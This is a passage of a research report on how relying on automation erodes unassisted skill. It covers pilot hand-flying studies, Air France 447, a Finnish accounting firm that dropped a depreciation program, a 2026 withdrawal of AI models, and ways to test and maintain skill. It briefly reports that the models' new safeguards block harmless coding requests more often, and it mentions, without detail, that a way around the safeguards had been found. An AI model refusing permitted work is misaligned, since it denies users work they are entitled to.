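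A 1971 experiment that the paper recounts gives more reason to expect skill loss. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots kept most of their control skills but had become significantly worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the flight.

### Does hand-flying depend on recent practice?

A larger study found a clearer weakness in hand-flying. For *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann tested 126 randomly chosen pilots from a European airline. The pilots flew a simulated approach to Munich in gusty wind, with cloud down to 270 feet, and the autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) covers the same pilots and also reports their recent practice.

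| Group | Pilots | Average flying hours | Landings in the past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 3,438 | 16.1 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 11,276 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 7,204 | 2.4 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 14,969 | 3.5 |

The long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying hours or years since flight school.

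In an earlier study, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (2014), Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues checked the performance of 57 pilots against licensing limits. Seven of 27 long-haul captains (26%) exceeded a limit, compared with two of 30 short-haul first officers (7%). That difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.07 by a rough calculation), but the captains' typical deviations were also more than twice as large as the first officers', which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

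The main weakness of these studies is that the short-haul pilots flew an Airbus A320 and the long-haul pilots an A340, which is more than four times as heavy. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but no pilot flew both, so the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of practice from that of aircraft type. Age is less likely to explain the difference, because the long-haul first officers were younger on average than the short-haul captains (36 against 43) and fleet type was still the strongest predictor.

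These results conflict with Casner's less than they first appear to. Casner counted an approach error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, whereas the licensing limit is one dot, normally about half of that. A pilot can therefore become noticeably less precise and still pass Casner's test. His pilots were also paid volunteers, who may have been more confident in their flying than randomly chosen pilots. He compared different skills in the same people and had no comparison group that had flown by hand more often. Casner found no significant link between recent practice and hand-flying errors, but he was very unlikely to detect one because his sample included only two pilots who practised without any aids.

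The studies suggest that pilots who don't practice hand-flying become less precise but can usually still land the aircraft. Even so, a quarter of the long-haul captains would have failed a licensing check. Pilots' ability to keep track of the flight seems more likely than their hand-flying to break down completely.

Pilots may not notice the decline. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. They believed they were still highly skilled, but their performance on every manoeuvre was below the standard for a US airline licence.

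### After a year or two away

Working pilots still watch the automation every day. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), examined what happens when pilots stop flying altogether. It compared eight current airline pilots with eight who had been away for 6 to 12 months and eight who had been away for 12 to 24 months. All 24 flew a simulated trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles in an Airbus A320 or a Boeing 737.

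The pilots who had been away still understood the basic principles of flight and remembered the normal sequence of a trip, but they had more trouble remembering how the automation worked. Those who had been away longest were more likely to engage the autopilot in the wrong mode, and some knew what information they wanted but not which page of the flight computer it was on. Pilots of automated aircraft therefore have more to forget, since they need to remember how to operate the automation as well as how to fly without it.

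Some mistakes were unrelated to time away. Half of the 24 pilots programmed a hold, in which an aircraft circles while it waits, incorrectly, and the current pilots did no better than the others. The pilots may never have learned the task well, or may rarely have needed it.

Recall improved during the simulated flight, as one would expect if the pilots' earlier learning helped them relearn faster. This is encouraging for an airline that can retrain returning pilots before they carry passengers. But the study had only eight people in each group and made mostly qualitative comparisons, so it provides better evidence of which knowledge is fragile than of how fast it fades. Lubold and colleagues also left out equipment failures, so they did not test an emergency takeover.

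### Has the skill faded, or has the pilot lost track?

A takeover can fail even if the pilot's skills are intact, because the pilot may not know what the aircraft is doing. Aviation researchers call this a loss of situation awareness. Bainbridge had described the same problem in industrial plants. People who control a process by hand have an up-to-date picture of its state and what it will do next, which she called "working storage". This picture takes time to build, and operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over immediately must make decisions without it.

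Practice can restore a faded skill, but a pilot who has lost track of what the plane is doing needs clearer displays, earlier warnings or more time. To find out which problem is more common, researchers could randomly assign pilots to face the same failure either while hand-flying or while relying on the autopilot. If only the autopilot group struggled, the likely cause would be lost awareness, but if both groups did, their flying skills would be in doubt.

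The Munich test came close to the first of these conditions. The pilots knew that the autopilot had failed and had eight minutes to settle into flying by hand, so their errors probably reflect skill. Casner's instrument faults combined both problems, because the pilots had to notice a hidden fault and then fly correctly despite it.

### Air France 447

The same mixture makes accidents hard to interpret. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people aboard. The *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, France's accident investigation agency, says ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. At 2:10:05 the speed readings became wrong and the autopilot disconnected. The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes earlier, so two copilots were at the controls. The aircraft stalled and hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing everyone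 aboard.

The BEA lists both kinds of failure among the causes. The crew made control inputs that destabilised the aircraft, which suggests poor handling. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* quotes the investigators on the pilot's "excessive handling inputs in roll and a sharp nose-up input". The crew also did not connect the loss of airspeed readings with the right procedure, and never diagnosed the stall. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The chief investigator said the copilots never understood that they were in a stall, according to DW's *Pilot error, sensors blamed* (2012). FlightGlobal reports that just under two minutes after the initial upset, one pilot said, "I have no more displays", and the other, "We have no valid indications".

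Poor handling and a misunderstanding of the situation could each have caused the other. A pilot who pulls up too sharply puts the aircraft in a state they did not expect, which makes the instruments harder to believe. A pilot who has misunderstood the situation will make the wrong inputs, even if their handling skills are good.

Another possibility is never-skilling, meaning that the copilots had little high-altitude flying skill to lose. AVweb reports that neither had been trained to hand-fly the jet at high altitude. According to FlightGlobal, the investigators attributed the excessive inputs to shock at the autopilot's disconnection, which the lack of training made worse. Haslbeck and colleagues cite the crash as an example of inadequate flying skills due to a lack of recent practice and training.

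Nobody can repeat the flight with a better-practised crew, but Casner's airspeed fault was a rough equivalent. Fifteen of his 16 pilots also flew into a stall warning, which suggests that the Air France crew's first mistakes were not unusual. Unlike the Air France crew, 14 of Casner's pilots lowered the nose at the first warning, and all but one eventually diagnosed the problem. However, they were in a simulator and expected to be tested, which would have reduced the shock.

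### What the rules ask of pilots

US airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in their type of aircraft, or in an approved simulator, within the past 90 days. This is a low standard for hand-flying. The long-haul first officers in the Munich study averaged 2.4 landings in 30 days, or about seven in 90, so a typical one would have easily met the US requirement despite the decline in precision.

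Airlines also have to train and check pilots regularly. In Europe, they normally check each pilot's proficiency every six months, usually in a simulator. Since 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots to hand-fly with unreliable airspeed and to recover from a full stall, two things the crew of Air France 447 was unable to do.

Regulators mostly rely on advice when it comes to hand-flying on ordinary flights. *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, a working group's report to the FAA, raised concerns about declining pilot knowledge and skills, and devoted the first of its 18 recommendations to manual flying. The FAA's 2022 circular on managing an aircraft's flight path encourages airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand and to avoid overly prescriptive automation policies, according to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025). The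 European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which updated its own bulletin in June 2025, recommends that pilots assess the risks before flying manually.

That caution is reasonable, because hand-flying adds to the crew's workload while they are carrying passengers. But some airlines discourage or prohibit hand-flying on all passenger flights. Pilots may also avoid it because airlines automatically monitor flight data and could notice an imprecise approach. Halldale reports a survey of 23 airlines in which 30% admitted that they knew little about how well their pilots could fly manually. The survey asked managers about policy and did not test pilots, so it is weak evidence for the "crisis" in the headline.

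### Do the rules work?

There is little direct evidence that simulator sessions maintain manual flying skill. In the comparison of 57 pilots, the long-haul captains flew less precisely than the first officers, although both groups had four simulator sessions a year. Haslbeck and colleagues infer that everyday flying matters more than simulator training. However, they report that the captains' last two sessions had focused on command decisions, while the first officers had practised manual flying. The difference could therefore reflect what the pilots practised in the simulator, in which case better sessions might close the gap.

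Practising failures may not prepare pilots for unfamiliar ones. Seven of Casner's 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their airline's recurrent training, but they dealt with the three faults no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that the training covers only a few familiar failures. Bainbridge had anticipated this difficulty and recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses, because nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault.

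She also suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that was impractical. *Flying the Needles* proposes something similar for airlines, such as moving pilots more often between long-haul and short-haul flying. An airline could test this by randomly choosing which long-haul pilots get extra short-haul flights, then giving all of them the same surprise failure in a simulator a few months later. These studies instead compared pilots whose schedules already differed, so they can show that recent practice goes with better flying, but not how much skill extra practice would restore.

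## What happens when an organisation loses a system it relied on?

Airlines regularly check whether each pilot can still fly, but an office has no such check unless its managers create one. Besides individual skill, the capacity to carry on without a system requires someone who knows what the system did, up-to-date written procedures, and enough staff to do the work more slowly. After 2015, when it dropped a program that had done part of its accountants' work for years, a Finnish accounting firm learned how much of this capacity it had lost.

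### The program and its removal

*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described the firm, under the name AccComp. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) added more interviews and a theory of how the firm's staff lost their skills. AccComp has nearly 1,000 employees and keeps the books of other companies, including energy companies with a lot of buildings and machinery.

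Accountants call long-lasting property fixed assets and spread its cost over several years as depreciation. In Finland, a company can record one amount of depreciation in its accounts and a different one for tax. If a company writes off €20,000 of a machine's value in its accounts but deducts only €15,000 for tax, somebody has to keep track of the remaining €5,000. Otherwise, the differences add up over the years and become hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants mostly learn this work by doing it.

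In 2008, the firm bought a program made for the task. It used the program for over a decade according to the 2018 paper, but for seven years according to the 2023 paper. Accountants entered each asset's price and depreciation method. The program then calculated the depreciation, produced reports in the format of the tax forms, and prepared answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask.

In 2015, managers decided to move the whole company to one accounting system. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to manage them in Excel. The accountants pleaded to get the automatic functions back, but the managers thought accountants should know how to do this work themselves. The managers did not realise how much the accountants had come to rely on the old program.

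### What the staff could no longer do

The accountants often did not know how to calculate or report depreciation by hand. When the head of the unit asked one accountant where some figures in a tax report came from, the accountant could only say that they came from the program's report.

They had also lost track of what the job involved. The old program had automatically allocated the differences between depreciation in the accounts and depreciation for tax. During planning for the new system, this function was described as a "luxury feature", and the firm left it out. The accountants could not object because they did not know that the program had been doing this step or that it was necessary, so for a while nobody did it.

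The balance sheets stopped matching, and the tax agency and clients began to ask why. One client asked, "How can we trust your figures now?" According to the 2023 paper, these questions started some months after the change, while an accountant quoted in the 2018 paper says it took a year to notice the problem. By then the firm could not fix it alone. It hired consultants from the program's maker, who traced the missing amounts and produced correct tax reports. One accountant said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

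### How the firm recovered

The accountants could still open old client records in an offline copy of the program, so they worked backwards from its figures to its method. They studied tax law and the program's manual, asked colleagues in other departments, and wrote manuals of their own. The firm held workshops on example cases and made Chamber of Commerce courses compulsory.

By mid-2017, about two years after the change, their skills were clearly improving. Neither paper reports whether or when they fully recovered. The team leader, whom the 2023 paper calls John, said, "Those were really excruciating times."

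The firm had to pay for consultants and training, and the accountants lost a lot of time. One of them had previously handled fixed assets alongside her main work, but now spent most of her time on them and disliked the change. Neither paper gives figures for the money and time lost, or for what the program had saved, so nobody can tell whether buying it was a mistake. Several years of faster work may well have outweighed the two difficult years. Removing the program before finding out everything it did was more clearly a mistake.

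The firm was also fairly lucky in how it lost the program. It kept the old records, and the maker was still in business and willing to help. A firm whose supplier had gone bankrupt might have had neither the records nor the help.

### The causal loops

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with a pattern that the management writer Peter Senge calls "shifting the burden". Someone who is tired can sleep more or drink coffee. Coffee works faster, but it makes the lack of sleep easier to ignore, so the person comes to need more coffee. For the accountants, the burden was a slow and complicated task. They could reduce that burden by getting better at the task or by leaving the task to the program.

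The theory has four loops, each of which ends where it began:

| Loop | Steps |
|---|---|
| Mindfulness | Heavier burden → more attentive work → more skill → lighter burden |
| Reliance | Heavier burden → more reliance on the program → lighter burden |
| Individual skill erosion | More reliance → more complacency → less attentive work → less skill → heavier burden → more reliance |
| Organisational skill erosion | More reliance → better business results → more complacent managers → less pressure to keep skills up → less attentive work → less skill → heavier burden → more reliance |

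The mindfulness and reliance loops are self-limiting, because as the burden gets lighter, people have less reason to continue either one. But the two erosion loops are self-reinforcing, because reliance leads to more reliance.

What the table calls attentive work has three parts, and the accountants let all of them slip:

- **Activity awareness** means knowing which steps the task involves. The program could show how it had reached a figure, but the accountants rarely looked.
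- **Competence maintenance** means keeping up with the rules. An accountant called Amy often stopped listening during internal training, because the program would apply any new tax rule anyway.
- **Output assessment** means checking the results. The accountants sent the program's reports to the tax agency without examining them, although they were legally responsible for them. When the agency had questions, an accountant called Mary copied and pasted the program's answers.

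The interviews support most of the individual loop, in which reliance leads to complacency, careless work and lost skill. They give much less support to its last steps, in which lost skill makes the task more burdensome and so increases reliance. While the program worked, nobody had to do the task by hand, so nobody would have felt the extra burden. The accountants had also handed nearly everything over to the program, which left little room for their reliance to grow. The result would have been the same without a loop, if the program had simply taken over the work and the accountants' unused skills had faded.

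If the loop is real, a little early neglect grows by itself, so a firm should act early to prevent skill loss. Researchers could test for a loop by measuring skill and reliance several times in the same people and checking whether those who lose skill then hand over more of their work. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest repeated surveys of this kind, but their model isn't quantitative and can't predict how fast a skill will fade.

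### Why did nobody notice?

The accountants had no reason to worry, because the program rarely made mistakes. Neither the tax office nor the auditors complained about its reports. "There was no danger," said Sue, an accountant with 15 years at the firm, "because [it] worked." Everyone could see how well the accountants performed with the program (A), but not how they would perform without it (U1).

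The firm's safeguards may have made the problem harder to see. The firm had made one accountant the program's "key user", who took outside courses and passed on what they learned. The others could skip those courses, and nobody tested their knowledge. Managers could therefore believe that the firm was maintaining its expertise when most of it depended on one person. The program's explanations had a similar effect on the accountants, who felt safe relying on it because they could always look up how it worked.

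Managers also had little reason to look for a problem. The program freed the accountants for other work, and John recalled that "all was well" as long as they had it.

### How much can one case prove?

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues conducted 25 interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had experienced the loss themselves. The interviews began in November 2016, after the change, so these people described from memory how skilled they had been years before, and nobody ever tested them.

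Some of what the papers call deskilling was people never learning the skill in the first place. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues say in the 2018 paper that one of the accountants had not done this work before the program arrived. The lengths of service in the 2023 paper suggest that this was common. Of the six interviewees who handled fixed assets, only Sue had joined the firm long before 2008, although John had learned the work elsewhere.

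The task had changed as well. Before 2008, the accountants did a lot by hand, with help from a customised module in the firm's general business software. After 2015 they had spreadsheets instead. The tax rules also change often, so even someone who remembered everything from 2008 would have had to catch up. The accountants would therefore have had some difficulty even if nobody had forgotten anything.

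The researchers came across the case by accident, during a broader study of automation. They pursued it because the loss was striking, and a firm that drops a program without trouble is unlikely to become a case study. The case therefore can't show how often this happens.

To check their model, the researchers presented it to four people at two other accounting companies, who found it convincing and said that skill erosion was a real concern in their field. But the researchers had chosen them partly for their interest in the subject, and their agreement doesn't show that the model is correct.

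The case is still good evidence that such a loss is possible. Professionals with legal responsibility for their work lost the ability to do part of it, despite having training and explanations available, and their managers did not notice for years. Researchers could learn how common this is by comparing firms that gave up the same program with firms that kept it, as the 2018 paper suggests.

### Losing an AI model overnight

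AccComp's managers chose when to drop the program, but companies that rent an AI model over the internet may not have that choice. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the US government ordered it to bar all foreign nationals from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government had learned of a way to get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

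McCann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* that the models returned on 1 July, after 19 days. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the United States had enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model. The United States may do this again. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the government's current approach as a de facto licensing system and notes that the government has not published the framework behind it.

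Users had only had Fable 5 for three days, so they had little time to become dependent on it. Anthropic's older models also stayed available, so most people could switch to those. The technology site ServeTheHome reported that one of its software projects was "stopped in its tracks" because the older models were much less accurate at the task. Cosmic, a company that runs AI agents for its customers, says in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that it automatically moved all their work to the older model Opus 4.8, with no downtime.

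Substituting one model for another keeps the work going, but the work is still assisted. Cosmic's customers went from one level of assisted performance (A) to a somewhat different one, and learned nothing about what their staff could do alone (U1). AccComp found out that its staff had lost a skill only because it had no substitute. If substitution always works as smoothly as it did for Cosmic's customers, an organisation may never discover such a loss.

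Cosmic's arrangement replaces a missing model with another from the same provider, so it would not help if the provider's whole service failed. *Total Recall*, from the research and consulting firm Forrester, gives better advice. It recommends being able to move work between providers, testing substitute models before they are needed, and exploring models that run on a company's own computers. These measures would protect a company against most withdrawals, but they still depend on some AI model being available.

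| | Accounting program, 2015 | Fable 5, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time in use | At least seven years | Three days |
| Who ended it | The firm's own managers | The US government |
| Warning | A planned change | None |
| What users had instead | Spreadsheets | Older AI models |
| How long it was gone | Permanently | 19 days |

The June withdrawal is therefore good evidence that a company can lose an AI model without warning, but we can't learn much from it about what happens to people who have relied on one for years. We can learn more from service outages in which people have to keep working without the system. The customer-support agents who lost their AI assistant during outages still worked faster than they had before they got it. But they had kept reading and answering every customer's messages themselves, whereas the accountants had left nearly the whole task to the program.

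A service may return in a different form. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the new safeguards block harmless requests more often during routine coding, and pass blocked requests to Opus 4.8. A company that had built its work around the original model might have had to adjust twice, first to losing the model and then to the changes when it returned.

### When the last person who remembers leaves

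AccComp's accountants could relearn the work partly because some of them had known it before. People who once knew the work can relearn it faster, but an organisation loses that advantage when they leave. A replacement who has only ever used the program has to learn the work from scratch.

A simple model shows how quickly this can happen. If a share q of the staff leaves each year, the chance that any one person is still there after t years is (1 − q)^t. If n people knew the old way of working, and each decides independently whether to leave, the chance that all of them have gone is

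(1 − (1 − q)^t)^n

The table uses invented numbers, with five people who once did the work unaided and 15% of staff leaving each year.

| Years since the system arrived | Average number of the five still there | Chance that none are |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 | 5% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 33% |
| 15 | 0.4 | 63% |
| 20 | 0.2 | 82% |

Retraining takes more time as experienced people leave. If the work takes ten weeks to learn and two to relearn, five experienced people would need ten weeks of training in total. After ten years, a typical team would have one experienced person and four newcomers, who would need 42 weeks. Once the last experienced person had left, the team would need 50 weeks and a teacher from outside.

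People do not leave at random. AccComp's key user was unhappy about the decision to drop the program and left soon afterwards, just when the firm most needed someone who understood fixed assets. Removing a system can drive away the people who know most about the work, in which case the model is too optimistic.

A manual can preserve some of what these people know by listing the steps, including ones that a program has been doing unnoticed. But it needs updating whenever the rules change, and it is a poor substitute for experience in work that depends on judgment, such as fixed-asset accounting.

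An organisation that has lost all its experienced people can still recover if somebody elsewhere has kept the skill. The US Navy could turn to the Merchant Marine Academy for celestial navigation, and AccComp could turn to the program's maker. But if every firm in a field relies on the same program, the maker may be the only one left who understands the work. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out that losing a skill gives the supplier more bargaining power, and a firm with nobody else to turn to would struggle to leave its supplier.

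## How can unassisted ability be measured and kept up?

The Finnish firm's managers could have discovered their accountants' loss of skill in time only by testing them without the program while it still worked. Such tests require more cases than most managers would expect, and some people don't want to work without AI even when researchers pay them.

### Why assisted results and self-assessment mislead

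People who do well with an aid may do less well alone than their aided results suggest. In the experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, people used five clues to work out the order of six objects. They first worked alone. For the next 20 minutes, some of them could ask an AI for help, and then everyone worked alone again. Each request to the AI, a simulation that was always right, revealed where one object belonged. The researchers counted how many objects people placed correctly per minute, and used everyone's results from the middle phase to predict their results in the last.

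For the 49 people who had asked for help, the prediction was too high by an average of 0.22 objects a minute, or about 6% of what they then achieved alone. For the 75 who had not, it was too low by an average of 0.15. Each error follows from the other, because the errors of a fitted line average zero across the whole group. These are errors in a statistical prediction and don't show how people rated themselves, but a manager who judges staff by their assisted work could make the same mistake.

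The researchers randomly assigned 124 people to have no AI, AI at 0.1 points per request, or AI at 0.18 points per request. People with access chose whether to use it, and 33 of the 82 never did, so those who asked for help may have differed from the rest to begin with. The randomised groups provide only weak evidence of harm. Between the first phase and the last, people without AI improved by 1.95 objects a minute, those charged 0.18 points by 1.66, and those charged 0.1 points by 1.32. The gap between the no-AI group and the 0.1-point group could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.2 in a two-sided test). All three groups improved, so any harm was slower learning rather than a lost skill.

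How accurately people rate themselves depends on the question. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI raised people's scores by about 3 points, but people overestimated their scores by about 4. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) found that people could predict how long simple tasks would take them alone, but underestimated how long the tasks would take with AI. People may therefore judge their unaided work well when it is easy and familiar. They are less reliable judges of expert skills they rarely use, as with the airline pilots who thought they still flew well by hand but fell below the licence standard.

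People may also avoid the unassisted practice that would show them how good they are. According to *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), they misjudge how hard a task would be without AI and are generally unaware of how often they use it for simple tasks.

### Testing people without the aid

The baseline (U0) can only be measured before people start using the aid. If an organisation introduces the aid in stages, it can also estimate U* from the staff who don't have it yet.

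After that, staff need regular unassisted cases that they have not seen before. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* recommends rotating matched sets of cases, so that some people get a set in the first test and others get it later. Otherwise, a harder set in a later test could look like a decline in skill. Each test also gives staff practice, which helps employers prevent skill loss but makes it harder for researchers to measure.

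Test cases should resemble the ones people would face if the aid failed. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that an automated checker may fail because the work has changed, leaving the staff who take over with unfamiliar cases. They also recommend checking whether people decide in time and counting false alarms, since a reviewer who rejected everything would never miss an error.

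A test that people expect may show them at their best. Liu and colleagues took the aid away without warning, which is a good model for low-stakes tasks. A hospital could not ethically do that to a doctor during a procedure, but it could use recorded procedures and ask doctors to agree in advance to a few unannounced tests a year. Announced tests are still useful for measuring what people can do when they try hard, but an unannounced test more closely resembles an outage of the aid.

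### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a hospital wants to detect a fall in adenoma detection as large as the one in Poland, from 28.4% to 22.4%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false positive if nothing has changed. The number of unassisted cases it needs in each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

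where p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% and 80% standards. This gives

n = 7.85 × (0.203 + 0.174) / 0.0036 ≈ 820

The 19 Polish doctors averaged about 34 unassisted procedures each in the three months after AI arrived. At that pace, one doctor would need six years to reach 820 in one period, and at least another six in the other period if the pace was the same. With one year of cases in each period, the hospital could reliably detect only a fall of about half, to around 15%. One doctor's skill could therefore decline for years before anyone could prove it.

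Pooling cases helps, since all 19 doctors together would reach 820 in about four months. But one doctor's improvement can offset another's decline in the average. More cases also don't help if the patients have changed, which was one of the main doubts about the Polish study.

Seeded tests need fewer cases than measurements taken during ordinary work. A tester plants known errors among cases that experts have already checked, and counts how many of the errors people find. In an ordinary colonoscopy, nobody knows whether a patient without a detected adenoma had none. If 40% of patients have an adenoma (an invented figure), detection rates of 28.4% and 22.4% mean that doctors find adenomas in 71% and 56% of the patients who have them. To detect that fall using recordings that all contain an adenoma, the hospital would need about 160 recordings per test instead of 820 procedures. It would also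 need recordings without adenomas to measure false alarms. However, a recording tests only whether a doctor notices a growth, not whether they would have moved the camera to reveal it.

Gan and Gan combine hits and false alarms in a standard measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A reviewer who catches 50% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of clean cases has a d′ of 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. A second reviewer who catches 79% of errors but wrongly flags 20% of clean cases has about the same d′, so the second reviewer flags cases more readily but is no better at telling errors from clean work.

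Even seeded tests are imprecise. With 100 errors and 100 clean cases, the standard error of the first reviewer's d′ is about 0.25. By a rough calculation, the reviewer's true hit rate could be from 32% to 68% at the same false-alarm rate. The test could show that the reviewer was far below a 90% target, but it would usually miss a fall from 50% to 45%. To measure smaller losses, Gan and Gan suggest longer gaps between tests, more cases or pooling results across people.

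### When people won't work without AI

These tests can't be run if people refuse to take them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had this problem with its studies of experienced software developers. Its first trial, in early 2025, had 16 participants. Fortune reports that they expected AI to speed them up, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025. The 57 developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR chose at random whether they could use AI for each one. METR (2026) reports that more developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours alone. Another completed none of the tasks assigned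 to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for the ten returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because the people and tasks missing from the study were those for which developers expected AI to help most.

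The trial measured speed, not skill, and a developer who refuses to work without AI may still be able to do so. But refusals would distort a test of unassisted ability. If the people who depend most on AI decline to take part, the results will overstate how capable the whole group is without it.

METR had not settled on a new design when it published this account in February 2026. It was considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and a fixed set of tasks that developers could not choose. It was also considering randomising people instead of tasks, so that each developer used AI either for everything or for nothing, but it expects this would make recruitment even harder. For measuring ability, fixed tasks look best because developers cannot hold back the ones they dread. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* raises the possibility that it is already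 too late to collect much more data of this kind.

An employer can measure unassisted ability more easily than a researcher can, because it can make unassisted tests part of the job, as airlines do with simulator checks.

### Scheduled practice and what it costs

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) recommends alternating between assisted and unassisted work, but the study did not test this. The closest evidence is from a trial in which healthcare providers benefited from monthly CPR practice. It supports the idea that practice slows the loss of skill, but the providers did not have an aid doing the task for them between sessions. Nobody seems to have run a similar trial with skilled workers who use AI.

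Some regulators require practice. Gan and Gan describe the American rules for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take a yearly operating test. But rules and advice achieve little if nobody checks whether people follow them. The US aviation regulator had been encouraging pilots to fly by hand, but government auditors found in 2016 that it was poorly placed to determine how often they did.

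Practice without the aid reduces output, and the loss is larger when the aid helps more. If the aid makes someone g times as fast, and they spend a share s of their working time without it, their output falls by s × (1 − 1/g). If they instead do a share s of their tasks without it, their output falls by 1 − 1/(1 + s(g − 1)). The table shows the loss when s is 10%.

| Speed with the aid | 10% of time unaided | 10% of tasks unaided |
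|---|---|---|
| 1.15 times as fast | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Twice as fast | 5% | 9% |
| 10 times as fast | 9% | 47% |

The top row matches the average gain among the customer-support agents, who would lose little time to practice. The bottom row matches the developer who compared 2 hours with 20. An employer with a very powerful aid should schedule practice by the hour, because slow unaided tasks would otherwise take up about half of people's time.

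Practising without AI can also lower the quality of care. In colonoscopy trials, AI raised the adenoma detection rate by about 8 percentage points on average. If a hospital did one in ten colonoscopies without AI, doctors would miss adenomas in about 8 more patients per thousand. They could avoid these misses by practising on simulators and recorded cases instead, if that maintains the same skill.

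### Judging first and giving hints

People can also practise while using the aid by attempting the problem before they see the AI's answer. In the logic-puzzle study, those who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help improved more, while the number of requests made no difference. But people chose how long to work alone, so those who persisted may have been more motivated.

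*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* reports a randomised trial with 552 adults, in which some judged whether claims were true before seeing the AI's verdict. About eight days later, those who had judged first did not show the expected advantage. If anything, they did slightly worse (odds ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.00).

That experiment tested learning over about a week, so it provides little evidence on whether judging first would help an expert keep a skill for years. Judging first might help, because the expert would use the skill on every case. It would also give the employer a steady supply of unassisted results with little harm to the final answers, since the AI could still correct them. Those results could underestimate people's ability, though, because someone who knows that the AI will check their work may try less hard. The main drawback is the time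 people spend on their first judgment.

Giving hints instead of solutions has stronger support, but mainly as a way to help people learn. In the Turkish school trial, the tutor that gave hints avoided the harm done by the ordinary chatbot. Students also did better during practice with the tutor than with the chatbot, so getting hints instead of solutions didn't lower their assisted performance.

A British classroom trial, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), compared an AI tutor supervised by humans with human tutors working alone. Students helped by the AI got the first question of the next unit right 66.2% of the time (uncertainty range 61.1% to 71.2%), compared with 60.7% (55.8% to 65.4%) for those helped by a human. The ranges overlap, so the AI's advantage is not certain.

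The students in both trials were learning something new, whereas an endoscopist with 27 years of experience doesn't need a hint about what an adenoma looks like. An equivalent for experts might be software that waits a few seconds before marking a growth, to give the doctor a chance to find it first. The drawback is that some growths would leave the screen before the software marked them.

Hints also help only people who are willing to use them. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites surveys of science and engineering students in which 54% used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers. If an ordinary chatbot is easily available, many students may prefer it to hints.

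### Rotation and a reserve of specialists

Rotation moves people regularly between assisted and unassisted work. The evidence is observational and mixed. Short-haul pilots flew more precisely by hand than long-haul pilots, but the two groups flew different aircraft. Among doctors who used AI only some of the time, unassisted detection fell in Poland but not in Japan. Rotation reduces output at least as much as the same amount of scheduled practice, and more if people have to qualify for two jobs.

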